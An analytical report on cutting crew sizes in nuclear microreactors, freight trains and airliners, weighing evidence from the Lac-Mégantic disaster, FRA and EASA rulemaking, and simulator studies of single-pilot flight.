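The attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia filed an objection on 15 June 2026, *Comments of Attorneys General of New Mexico, California, Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts* (2026). They call many of the designs "largely untested and experimental" and argue that the NRC is handing its main job to industry, because each company could choose its own definitions, design standards and quality assurance programme. They say states would then have few objective benchmarks for judging whether a reactor provides the adequate protection the Atomic Energy Act requires. The attorneys general want the NRC to set technical requirements for each type of design and fuel, and to slow down if it lacks the knowledge to do so.

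The states also object to how the NRC counted costs. In its draft analysis, the agency estimates net savings to industry and itself of $3.76 billion or $11.84 billion, depending on the discount rate. The states say this leaves out their own costs, although their residents and workers would be the first to respond to a release. The omission matters especially for sites with no staff, because a company that removes its crew may in effect pass some of the work to a volunteer fire department.

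The NRC argues that the designs are too varied for one set of technical requirements. They use water, gas, liquid metal or molten salt as coolant, and many existing standards suit only one technology. A company could choose a standard but would have to justify it, and the NRC would still review the result. In *Part 57*, the Breakthrough Institute supports the general approach of fitting the regulatory burden to the actual risk. It thinks the rule could make low-consequence reactors easier to build without weakening the NRC's duty to protect the public, but says much will depend on the entry criteria and on the assumptions about remote and autonomous operation.

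Developers have been less specific in public about how few people they want. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, the NRC reports that stakeholders are interested in remote operation and monitoring, and it asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation. Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era* reports that several developers plan to use the new rule once it is final. Until one of them files a staffing plan, outsiders can't check whether the proposed crew could do its job.

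The proposal's dose limit of 1 rem is demanding and lets companies meet it in different ways, so the states go too far if they mean that the proposal has no meaningful standard at all. Their criticism is much stronger on autonomy, where the proposal requires an assessment but does not set a result it must reach. The planned pace also strengthens their criticism. The NRC hopes to issue operating licences within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application. Once it has settled questions about a standard design, later applicants could rely on the answers, so a mistake about the first unstaffed site could be repeated at many later ones.

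### Whether a small dose is reason enough

The argument for needing no operator is that even the worst analysed accident would do little harm. On the usual assumption that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by about 5 percent per 100 rem, a dose of 1 rem would add about 1 in 2,000 to the lifetime risk of the most exposed person outside the fence. Most people would receive a lower dose. It is hard to justify spending several million dollars a year on operators' wages to reduce such a small risk, especially when the accident itself is unlikely.

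The argument depends on the dose calculation being right. A first-of-a-kind reactor has no operating record, and the 1 rem limit applies to an accident that covers a broad range of design-basis accidents, not to everything that could happen. The NRC authorizes operators at these plants to depart from the licence in an emergency because it "cannot predict every possible scenario". That is a good reason to keep a person available, and also a reason to doubt a plan under which nobody is watching when such a scenario begins.

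The chance of an accident also grows with the number of reactors. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, a single reactor would probably run for its whole life without one, but a fleet of 1,000 would have one about every ten years. Even an accident that exposed people to only a small dose of radiation could require an expensive clean-up and perhaps leave a town without heat, and the dose limit measures neither of these harms.

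A small worst-case dose is therefore a good reason to require no operator action and, if help is fast enough, no operator on site, but not to leave the reactor unmonitored. The NRC could copy Part 53's requirement for continual monitoring into Part 57 and still let the person monitoring be hundreds of miles away. At the assumed wages, one remote monitoring post shared by ten 5-megawatt reactors would add about $2.50 to the cost of a megawatt-hour.

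## Freight trains with one driver or none

For decades, railways have cut crews on trains already in service, often without needing a regulator's permission. American freight trains carried about five people in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), an Eleventh Circuit appeals court ruling on crew size. The two are the driver, whom North American railways call a locomotive engineer, and the conductor, who leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Some railways have since cut the crew to the driver alone, and one mining company runs trains with nobody on board.

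### The runaway at Lac-Mégantic

Late on 5 July 2013, a driver working alone parked a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA) train for the night on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. Its 72 tank cars held 7.7 million litres of crude oil. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes in detail what happened next.

The driver set seven hand brakes, which hold a train without power, and tested them. But the locomotives' air brakes were still on during the test, so it could not show whether the hand brakes would hold the train by themselves. The lead locomotive was also smoking heavily. The driver discussed the smoke with a traffic controller in Maine, and they agreed to leave the engine running until morning. The driver then left for a hotel by taxi.

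Soon afterwards the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut down the engine, which put the fire out but also stopped the supply of air to the brakes. Holding the train on that slope took about 146,700 pounds of braking force, but the hand brakes provided only 48,600. The air brakes had made up the difference, but their pressure leaked away over the next hour. At about 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where the oil exploded and burned, killing 47 people.

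A parked train seems to be in a safe fallback state, but this one stayed put only while an engine ran.

### Permission that nobody had to give

MMA did not need the regulator's approval to run trains with one person. Another Canadian company, the Quebec North Shore and Labrador Railway, had tried one-person trains in 1996 and had a collision on the second day. The Board found that one-person operation contributed to that accident. The railway resumed one-person operation in 1997 under 69 conditions, which included at least 120 hours of training and devices to detect other trains nearby. MMA considered these conditions unattainable.

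The railways' own association drafted a revision of the national operating rules, and the regulator, Transport Canada, approved it in 2008. The new rules let one person carry out instructions that had required a driver and a conductor to act together, so railways no longer needed exemptions to run one-person trains.

Transport Canada's regional staff had doubts about the Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway (MMA), including its handling of fatigue and its compliance with rules. The regulator insisted on a risk assessment, but in February 2012 it told MMA that it did not give approvals for one-person operations and that the company only had to comply with existing rules. That July, MMA extended one-person operations to the line west of Lac-Mégantic.

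The company's assessment identified 16 risks and proposed safeguards. Some of them existed mostly on paper:

| What MMA planned | What the Board found |
|---|---|
| About four hours of training | A short briefing, sometimes within the hour before a driver's first solo trip |
| Contact with a traffic controller at least every 30 minutes | Drivers did not do this consistently |
| A procedure for one person taking over an unattended train | No procedure for one person securing a train and leaving it |

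MMA extended its radio coverage, fitted extra mirrors and found places where a helicopter could land to evacuate a driver. Transport Canada never checked whether the promised safeguards were in place or worked.

The most important omission was a procedure for one person to secure a train. MMA left it out because existing rules already covered securing a train, but those rules were written before the change to one-person crews. The company had not worked through the driver's tasks with its employees, the kind of analysis the NRC requires before it considers a smaller reactor crew.

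### What the Board concluded about crew size

A second person might have helped with the brakes or with the smoking locomotive, and the Board examined both possibilities.

Its tests showed that one person could set enough hand brakes in a reasonable time. Its survey of MMA trains found that two-person crews set the company's minimum number of hand brakes more consistently than drivers working alone. But the minimum for this train was nine, which would not have held it. The driver set seven, and at their average force, holding the train would have taken more than 21.

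The Board thought that the driver would probably not have recognised the need for more brakes even with a colleague there, because of the faulty test. This seems a little too confident, since part of a colleague's job is to notice such mistakes. But MMA trained its crews so poorly that the colleague might not have known the correct test either.

The train driver did get a second opinion on the locomotive from the controller, but told the controller that the smoke would probably settle. Neither mentioned the company's instruction to shut down a locomotive that smoked abnormally. Only the taxi driver questioned leaving the locomotive, because oil was landing on the taxi's windscreen, but the taxi driver had no authority to overrule a railway employee. The Board could not tell whether a conductor would have been more persuasive or would have agreed with the train driver.

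The Transportation Safety Board of Canada could not conclude whether one-person operation contributed to the 2013 Lac-Mégantic accident. It did conclude that the railway, Montreal, Maine & Atlantic (MMA), had failed to address critical risks of the change to one-person crews, and that Transport Canada had not supervised it adequately. The Board's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) lists 18 causes and contributing factors, so crew size would have been one of many even if its role had been proven. The Board also wrote that experience in other countries shows one-person trains can run safely if railways identify the risks and use technology and procedures to control them.

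Transport Canada (2013) issued an emergency directive that July, before these findings were available. It acknowledged that the cause was still unknown but said that the catastrophic results called for immediate action. The directive required at least two operators on trains carrying dangerous goods, according to BBC News' *Canada tightens rail laws after Lac-Megantic crash*, and barred railways from leaving those trains unattended on a main track. The ban on unattended trains dealt directly with what had happened at Nantes, while the two-operator requirement was a precaution.

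### Ten years of argument in the United States

The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) asked an advisory committee to study crew size a month after the Lac-Mégantic derailment, but the committee's working group could not agree. In March 2016 the FRA proposed a minimum crew of two, with exceptions. It admitted that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe than larger ones.

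In May 2019 the FRA withdrew the proposal because it lacked evidence that one-person crews were less safe. It called the connection between crew size and Lac-Mégantic "tangential at best", a stronger claim than the Canadian investigators made. It also declared that its decision overrode state laws requiring larger crews.

The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, cancelled the withdrawal in February 2021. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size* attributes the decision to inadequate public review. The judges also thought the FRA had in effect authorised one-person crews nationwide without answering the safety concerns many commenters had raised.

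The Federal Railroad Administration then reversed course. Its *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), which took effect on 10 June 2024, requires at least two crew members, except for operations that do not pose significant safety risks. The agency still had too little data to estimate the rule's benefits in dollars, but it defended the rule as a way to prevent a foreseeable kind of accident "even if the type of accident foreseen has not yet occurred".

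Hardly any new accident data on crew size had appeared in the meantime, but the missing data had supported very different decisions:

| Year | Decision | How the missing data counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | FRA drops its proposed rule | No proof of danger, so no minimum crew |
| 2021 | Ninth Circuit cancels the withdrawal | No proof of safety, so no nationwide permission for one person |
| 2024 | FRA requires two people | A railway that wants one person must usually make a safety case |
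| 2026 | Eleventh Circuit upholds the rule | FRA may act before accidents provide the proof |

### How to ask for a crew of one

The requirements are lighter for smaller railways. Those that had run one-person trains for at least two years before the rule took effect may continue, even when carrying hazardous materials. Smaller railways may also start new one-person operations that don't carry hazardous materials. In both cases they have to notify the FRA, adopt certain safety rules and eventually fit an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then brakes the train if the driver stops responding.

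The largest railways, known as Class I, need special approval, and so does a smaller railway that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person. The petition has to describe the route, track, speed, train size and working hours, among other things. It must also include a risk assessment, in which the railway:

- lists the hazards of going from two people to one;
- calculates the risk from each hazard;
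- proposes measures to reduce those risks, and calculates them again with the measures in place;
- gives evidence that the result is "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew.

Suppose a train breaks apart several miles from the nearest road. A conductor could walk back to inspect it while the driver stayed at the controls. A railway that wanted to remove the conductor might promise to send a mechanic by truck within 30 minutes. It would then have to plan for places a truck can't reach and for two trains breaking down at once.

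The FRA publishes each petition, takes comments for 60 days and normally decides within 120 days of receiving it. It may attach conditions, and a railway whose petition is approved must report safety data every year. Transport Canada required much less of MMA, since nobody had to approve the company's plan or check that the company followed it.

The FRA had first proposed a looser standard, that one-person operation be "consistent with railroad safety". It chose the stricter wording to provide a clearer baseline. The result resembles the equivalent-safety test that NRC staff use, but the FRA could not make this comparison from its own accident records. A railway can analyse individual hazards, as in the broken train example, but may struggle to show that the total risk is no higher. The railways told the court that the standard was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". The majority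 found no support for that claim, though the FRA's lawyer had said at the hearing that the agency expects two people to remain the general rule.

According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)*, the agency's regulations do not explicitly require trains to have a human operator, but were generally written on the assumption that they would. A railway whose automated trains did not comply with the regulations would have to petition the agency.

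### What the unions and the railways say

SMART-TD (2025), a large union of train crews, calls the two-person requirement a critical safety measure. Supporters of the requirement argue that two people catch each other's mistakes and that some jobs need a person outside the cab. A conductor can set hand brakes, separate a train that is blocking an ambulance at a crossing, or tell firefighters what the cars contain. If the driver collapses, the conductor can stop the train and give first aid. One former driver testified that a small child on the track did not react to the horn or bell, and that the conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and waved the child away.

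Stories like this are good evidence that a second person sometimes saves a life. They cannot show how often this happens, or whether a second person also causes accidents, because people are unlikely to attend a hearing to say that a colleague distracted them. Some railways claim that drivers pay more attention when alone.

The railways argue mainly that the accident record does not show one-person crews to be more dangerous. The Association of American Railroads called the rule "unfounded and unnecessary" (Lassen 2024, *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*). In 2019 the FRA itself knew of no accident with a one-person crew that a second member could have prevented. The industry also has positive train control, a system that stops trains to prevent certain collisions, speeding and movement through wrongly set switches. The FRA replies that the system sometimes fails and does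 not perform eight of a conductor's safety functions.

The clean record is weak evidence about the safety of putting one person in charge of a freight train nearly three miles long. Class I railways run their main lines with at least two people, so most American experience with one-person crews comes from smaller railways, some of whose trains stay below 25 miles an hour.

The FRA's own statistics are not much better as evidence about one-person crews. The agency pointed out that the rate of accidents from human error rose by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022. But most of those accidents probably involved crews of two or more, since that is how most trains run. The trend is a reason to worry about human error, but it doesn't measure how much worse a crew of one would be.

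If railways removed conductors, union members would lose jobs and the railways would save on wages. These financial interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to want data that neither side controls.

### The ruling of August 2026

Six railways and two trade associations challenged the 2024 rule in court. On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld it, two to one. Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote for the majority that Congress had given the FRA broad discretion over railway safety, and that the agency could rely on research, public comments and its own predictions without statistical proof. She cited an earlier opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, that an agency need not wait for harm to occur before acting to prevent it.

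Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented. The FRA had relied largely on six research reports that it had found insufficient in 2019, and she thought it had not adequately explained why they were now sufficient. The agency also cited longer trains, more human error and uncertainty about new technology, but she said it never connected these to crew size. Her criticism of the evidence is fair. The majority answered that the evidence was good enough for a precaution, especially as the rule lets railways apply for an exception.

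Branch has the better argument on costs. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mainly for equipment, paperwork and administration. It left out the wages of conductors whom railways might otherwise have removed, because a railway could avoid that cost by winning approval. The majority called the lost savings speculative and noted that the FRA had put net labour costs at only about $2 million in 2016. But if railways could eventually do without 10,000 conductors, at an assumed $100,000 a year each, they would save $1 billion a year, so a rule that delays those savings is expensive even if its benefits are worth the money.

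The ruling left the two-person requirement in force. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, the drivers' union, thanked the Trump administration for defending a rule that dates from the Biden administration, so support for it no longer follows party lines neatly. The National Taxpayers Union complains in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that no substantial data show the mandate to be necessary. The court decided that the FRA had acted reasonably, without finding that such data exist. Reasonableness is a much easier standard to meet than proof that two people are safer than one.

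### How much data a comparison would need

Suppose the accident rate of two-person trains is well known, and one-person trains really have r times that rate. Let E be the number of accidents the one-person trains would have at the two-person rate. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none, a trial needs approximately:

E = ((1.645 + 0.84√r) / (r − 1))²

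The table converts this into distance for two assumed accident rates. The higher one might describe ordinary accidents and the lower one major accidents.

| True increase with one person | E | Train-miles needed at 2 accidents per million | Train-miles needed at 1 accident per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 4 million | 800 million |
| 50% | 29 | 14 million | 2.9 billion |
| 25% | 107 | 54 million | 11 billion |
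| 10% | about 640 | 320 million | 64 billion |

A large railway could detect a big increase in ordinary accidents fairly quickly, but it will never be possible to tell from accident counts whether one-person crews make a disaster like Lac-Mégantic 10 percent more likely.

The trains also have to be comparable, however far they run. If one-person crews run short trains on quiet branch lines and two-person crews run oil trains through cities, a difference in accident rates may have nothing to do with crew size. A fair trial would use both kinds of crew on the same routes, preferably chosen at random.

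Investigators can learn faster from events that are more common than accidents. In its survey of hand brakes, the Canadian Board compared one- and two-person crews at the same railway on a task that matters to safety, and found a difference. Railways could make the same comparison for missed signals, late radio calls and the time it takes to deal with a breakdown. In a 2012 study for Transport Canada, the National Research Council recommended a two-year pilot programme with detailed monitoring. That advice was not binding, and MMA went ahead a few months later with no special monitoring plan.

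### Who should have to prove it

As long as the data are missing, the side that has to prove its case will probably lose. Railways may remove the conductor if the FRA must prove that a one-person crew is dangerous, but they must keep the conductor if they have to prove that such a crew is safe.

The case for putting this burden on the railways is much the same as for reactor companies. The railways hold most of the records, and a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal. Those harmed may include people who live beside the track and had no say in the decision.

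The objection is that the two-person crew never had to pass this test. Railways cut crews to two as technology improved, and no trial showed that they should stop there. A strict burden of proof can also prolong the lack of data, because a railway must show that one-person trains are safe before it can run them and collect the evidence.

The FRA could reduce this problem while keeping the burden of proof on railways. It could encourage trials in which one person does all the work while a second rides along and intervenes only in an emergency. The train would still have two people on board, and every intervention would provide useful data. The agency could also state in advance which results would justify approval. Otherwise, a railway has little reason to pay for a trial, since the FRA could always ask for more evidence.

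### Ore trains with nobody on board

The mining company Rio Tinto gathered evidence in a similar way before it took drivers off its iron ore trains in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. Its system, AutoHaul, first ran trains with a driver on board who could take over. By October 2017, AutoHaul was running about half of the network's train-kilometres this way, and Rio Tinto had completed a test run of nearly 100 kilometres with nobody on the train.

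Australia's Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator approved driverless trains in May 2018. That July, a train with no one on board took about 28,000 tonnes of ore 280 kilometres to the port of Cape Lambert. Australian law requires railways to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable. Unlike the FRA's standard, it does not specifically require a driverless train to be as safe as one with a driver.

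AutoHaul trains control their own speed and braking, while staff in Perth, some 1,500 kilometres away, monitor them and manage traffic. Rio Tinto improved the protection at public level crossings and installed cameras there. These measures matter more than having a driver watch the track, because a loaded ore train is over two kilometres long and stops so slowly that a driver who sees a car ahead can usually do little but brake and sound the horn.

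The location makes driverless operation much easier. Rio Tinto runs the mines, the railway and the ports, so it can design them to work together. Few people live near the line, and a derailment would spill iron ore rather than oil that could catch fire. American freight railways share track with passenger trains, pass through towns, carry toxic and flammable cargo, and have more than 200,000 level crossings. The Australian approval is therefore good evidence that a long freight train can drive itself, but much weaker evidence that one should do so through a large American city such as Chicago.

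The driverless trains have had accidents. In February 2024 a loaded one derailed on its way to the port of Dampier. In May 2024 another ran into stationary wagons near Karratha, and several of its locomotives and about 20 wagons left the track. Nobody was hurt in either. The collision raises more doubt about automation than the derailment does, because an automatic railway has to track all its wagons, including those that have stopped where they shouldn't.

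Trains with drivers also have accidents in the Pilbara. In November 2018 the driver of an ore train belonging to BHP, another mining company, got off to inspect it, and the train ran away with nobody on board for about 90 kilometres until controllers deliberately derailed it. These accidents are too few to show which system is safer. A fair comparison would need accident rates per kilometre on the same lines before and after the drivers left, and would have to separate out accidents caused by broken rails and wheels, which a driver can seldom prevent.

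## Airliners: the flight engineer removed, the second pilot kept

Airlines have already cut their cockpit crews from three people to two, and aircraft manufacturers are interested in a further cut. Many early jets carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who watched the engines and the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems from a separate panel. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that new jets could fly safely without the engineer. In 2025 researchers working for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) could not show that an airliner would be as safe with one pilot at the controls as with two, even in the quiet middle of a long flight.

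### A crew rule without a number

Under the US rule on an airliner's minimum crew, section 25.1523 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the manufacturer proposes a crew for each design and must establish that it is sufficient for safe operation. The 1983 reactor rule instead fixes a number. The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) summarises the factors that count under the airliner rule: each person's workload, how easily the right person can reach and work the controls, and the kinds of flight the aircraft will make.

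Appendix D to the same part of the regulations divides the work into six functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and systems, and making command decisions. It then lists ten workload factors:

1. how easy the controls are to reach and use;
2. how easy the instruments and warnings are to see, and how well they direct the crew to the right action;
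3. the number, urgency and complexity of procedures;
4. how hard and how long the crew must concentrate, including in emergencies;
5. how much monitoring the systems need during the flight;
6. tasks that take somebody away from their seat;
7. how far automation can isolate a failure without help from the crew;
8. communication and navigation work;
9. the chance that one emergency will lead to another;
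10. the incapacitation of a crew member, where the operating rules require at least two pilots.

A manufacturer can improve most of these factors by automating more of the work. The tenth is different because it concerns the loss of a person. It would no longer apply if a regulator changed the operating rules to allow one pilot, even though losing a pilot would matter most on those flights.

### The dispute over the DC-9-80

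In August 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified a new jet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a large American pilots' union, objected. An agreement with the union averted a walkout, and a three-member task force followed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. President Reagan gave the task force 120 days to do its work. Its members held ten days of public hearings, rode in cockpits and borrowed experts from NASA and the Air Force.

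Jets with two-person crews, such as the DC-9 and the Boeing 737, had been in service since the 1960s, and in 1980 they made about 42 percent of scheduled airline passenger departures. Some airlines still added a third person. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* recounts that United Airlines had to fly its 737s with three-person crews until 1981 because of union opposition.

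ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that a third person eased the pilots' workload at busy moments, helped look out for other aircraft and could step in if a pilot collapsed. They also said automation was less reliable than manufacturers claimed and sometimes added work. The manufacturers answered that a third person with too little to do would distract the other two. The task force noticed that individual pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

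The unions had a better case against the tests. McDonnell Douglas relied heavily on timing the crew's visible tasks, which doesn't measure mental work. Company and FAA pilots then flew typical airline routes with simulated failures, including an incapacitated pilot, and rated their own workload. The unions wanted the tests to use ordinary airline pilots and worse scenarios, and they wanted a simulator comparison between crews of two and three. The task force accepted some of the criticism but found that no better method had been generally accepted. It rejected the comparison because training, personality and cockpit design would hide the effect of crew size. NuScale later made such a comparison for reactor operators, but it tested only two crews of each size, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

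### What the accident record could show

The task force collected records of 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate | Crew of two | Crew of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
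| Crew-related, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The task force found only one statistically significant difference between two- and three-person crews, in total accidents per departure, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of it. Two-person crews had slightly fewer crew-related accidents per departure but more per hour flown. Departures are the fairer measure because most accidents happen near airports and the three-person group included the large long-distance jets.

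These rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two people and 51 with three. With so few accidents, the rate per departure for crews of two might have been anywhere from about half the rate for crews of three to nearly 40 percent higher (the 95 percent range for the ratio is about 0.5 to 1.4). The task force was right to call the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable", but the data do not show that crews of two were "at least as safe", as it concluded.

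Voluntary reports were no clearer. Crews of two seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude more often, but crews of three reported more near-collisions, 25 per million departures compared with 15 for crews of two. When a crew of three noticed another aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person had seen it first in 37 percent of cases, which suggests that having a third person sometimes helped. But electronic collision warnings could also alert crews to other aircraft, and the task force urged the FAA to introduce them quickly.

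The case for removing the engineer is stronger when it is based on how much work remained. The FAA counted ten changes between the previous DC-9 model and the DC-9-80 that reduced the pilots' workload, nine of them by eliminating tasks. The task force unanimously found the DC-9-80 safe with a crew of two. It thought the planned Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 could be too, but left it to their certification tests to show this. On very long flights, such as those over eight hours, it wanted airlines to carry relief crews.

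ALPA, the pilots' union, once opposed two-pilot crews but now defends them. In *Aviation's Safeguard*, it attributes the change to rigorous testing.

### One pilot flying while the other sleeps

The next proposal would reduce the number of pilots on long flights. In extended minimum-crew operations, one of two pilots would fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot for the whole flight. European rules now require two pilots on commercial jets and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

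European guidance already lets pilots nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The new plan would leave one pilot alone for up to two and a half hours.

After manufacturers approached EASA with these ideas, EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examined whether flying with one pilot at the controls during cruise could be as safe as flying with two. The group reviewed research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. It then worked through situations such as bad weather, fire and engine failure to see what would change if one pilot were asleep. The manufacturers did not give details of some planned systems, so the researchers could not judge whether these would make up for the missing pilot.

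### Two emergencies in an A350 simulator

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) tested nine crews in Munich in September 2024. Each crew flew two scenarios, usually with the more junior pilot at the controls while the captain "rested" in a briefing room or coffee bar. After returning, the captain was supposed to take no action and stay out of decisions until 15 minutes after being woken, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

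In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then became critical, while bad weather closed the nearest suitable airport, Lisbon. Four pilots called the captain back early, and the other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. From the second crew on, the researchers had told pilots to consider how disruptive it would be to interrupt the captain's rest, and one pilot said this was the main reason for not waking the captain right away. An airline that relied on these rest periods to fly with one fewer pilot would give its crews the same reason to wait.

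One pilot flying alone headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. The crew found the mistake only when the captain returned and they reviewed the decision together.

In the second scenario, two hydraulic systems failed between Scotland and Iceland. On a scale from 0 to 10, the lone pilots' median rating for mental demand was 7.9, against 3.0 in the medical emergency. Two pilots rated the hydraulic failure 10 and two rated it 0, so an average is a poor guide to how a particular pilot would cope.

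Across the 18 runs, eight pilots began a diversion before the captain was back on duty, and the crews later changed four of those decisions. Captains broke the 15-minute rule in 11 runs by entering data or joining in decisions too early, which shows that a captain who returns to an emergency is unlikely to wait that long before acting. The captains hadn't slept, so the trial cannot show how well a captain performs just after waking.

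### Waking up to an engine fire

The other experiment, which Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*, let pilots sleep. They planned to test ten crews twice each in an A320 simulator, but had trouble recruiting and tested five crews once each. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. In three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because an airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the rest period and faced the same fire 40 minutes after it ended.

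The woken crews dealt with the fire as fast as the others, but one of the three woken pilots did not feel fit to act, so the captain handled it alone. Even if all three runs count as successes, the formula used for NuScale's trials gives an upper bound of 63 percent on the failure rate here, so the runs are very weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless.

Fatigue also affected the pilots flying alone. According to the final report, four of the five crews reported high levels of it during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. The early start made this more likely, but long flights often continue through the night, so a plan that lets one pilot rest may leave a drowsy one in charge.

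### Five hazards without a full answer

The final report identifies five main problems with solo cruising, and the first is incapacitation. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation as well as a person can. Cabin crew could check the cockpit every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average. Cabin crew might also miss subtle signs, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

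Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, during which an airliner cruising at 900 kilometres an hour covers about 525 kilometres. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people have about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In this worst case, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time.

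The third hazard is fatigue, which gets worse when a lone pilot is bored and has nobody to talk to. The fourth is the loss of cross-checking, in which each pilot looks for the other's mistakes. Software could check some predictable tasks, such as a number typed into the flight computer, but the researchers found no substitute for a colleague who questions a decision. Reassigning the second pilot's tasks does not replace that pilot's second opinion, as with the reactor crews' technical advisor.

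The last hazard is that the lone pilot may need the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, but someone flying alone for two and a half hours would have to stay belted in throughout. A pilot who could not wait would have to hand control to a colleague who had just woken up.

### What EASA concluded

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and "within the limits of the research", nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that solo cruising was as safe as flying with two pilots. The study did not measure how much less safe it would be, and the simulator trials were far too small for that. The lack of proof counted against the smaller crew, as it did with American train crews.

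This seems the right result for the cockpits the study examined. It applies less clearly to a cockpit designed from the start for a single pilot, with automatic emergency descents, better alertness monitoring and software that suggests where to divert. The manufacturers could have strengthened their case by letting the researchers assess those systems.

The economic case is also incomplete. The final report forecasts extra costs for equipment and training but no clear savings, assuming that limits on pilots' working hours stay the same. Airlines would probably need looser limits before they could take a pilot off a long flight.

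EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" and prove its safety benefits in normal flights with two pilots. It would consider smaller crews only after that. This order is sensible because the new equipment can make flights safer even if the crew never shrinks. Flights with two pilots can also show how often the equipment misses something a person notices. A later trial would still have to test how a pilot behaves after two hours alone, perhaps with the second pilot awake nearby.

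AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) describes the research as paused. It is unclear whether EASA made a further decision in 2026.

### NASA's experiments with one pilot

In a study published in 2017, NASA and the FAA tested the larger step to a single pilot. They used a Boeing 737-800 simulator to compare a normal crew of two, a reduced crew and a pilot flying alone. The experiment covered six kinds of abnormal event, including a hydraulic leak and a drive shaft failure, and compared different pilots facing the same problem.

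ALPA's *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck* quotes the main result, that single pilots could overcome the failures but rated the workload and safety "unacceptable in an emergency condition". They also flew noticeably less well than crews of two, which is more convincing than the workload ratings alone because a pilot who dislikes the idea of flying solo might exaggerate the strain. But the 737 cockpit is designed for two people, so the experiment doesn't show how well a single pilot could fly in a cockpit designed for one.

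According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit safety organisation, NASA wanted the research to identify automation that could help crews of two and eventually make smaller crews possible, not only to make a case for keeping the second pilot.

Another NASA experiment put the two pilots in separate places during difficult diversions, as if one were helping from the ground. Their measured performance hardly changed, but each was more often confused about what the other was doing, and most preferred to sit together. A remote second pilot might therefore be useful, but would not fully replace one in the next seat.

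### What the manufacturers and pilots want

Airbus has been interested in single-pilot airliners for years. *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021), from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute, reports that Paul Eremenko, a former Airbus technology chief, said openly that the company was developing the technology. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) predicted that Airbus would continue its research after EASA's decision. Dassault, which makes business jets, sent two people to a workshop for the European study, according to minutes published by EASA. Their attendance shows the company's interest, but not which kind of operation it would support.

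The pilots' associations oppose both proposals. IFALPA, the international federation, told the assembly of the UN's aviation agency that automation can make two pilots safer but "cannot compensate for the only one remaining pilot". It doubts that anyone can reduce the added risks to a tolerable level. The European Cockpit Association believes the idea has stalled "for the time being at least", according to FLYER.

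Pilots' claims need checking because their jobs are at stake and their unions also predicted in 1981 that a smaller crew would be less safe, but the European researchers reached similar conclusions about the present technology. Removing the flight engineer also still left a second pilot to help when something went wrong, and flying with one pilot would remove that backup.

### An aircraft cannot stop in the air

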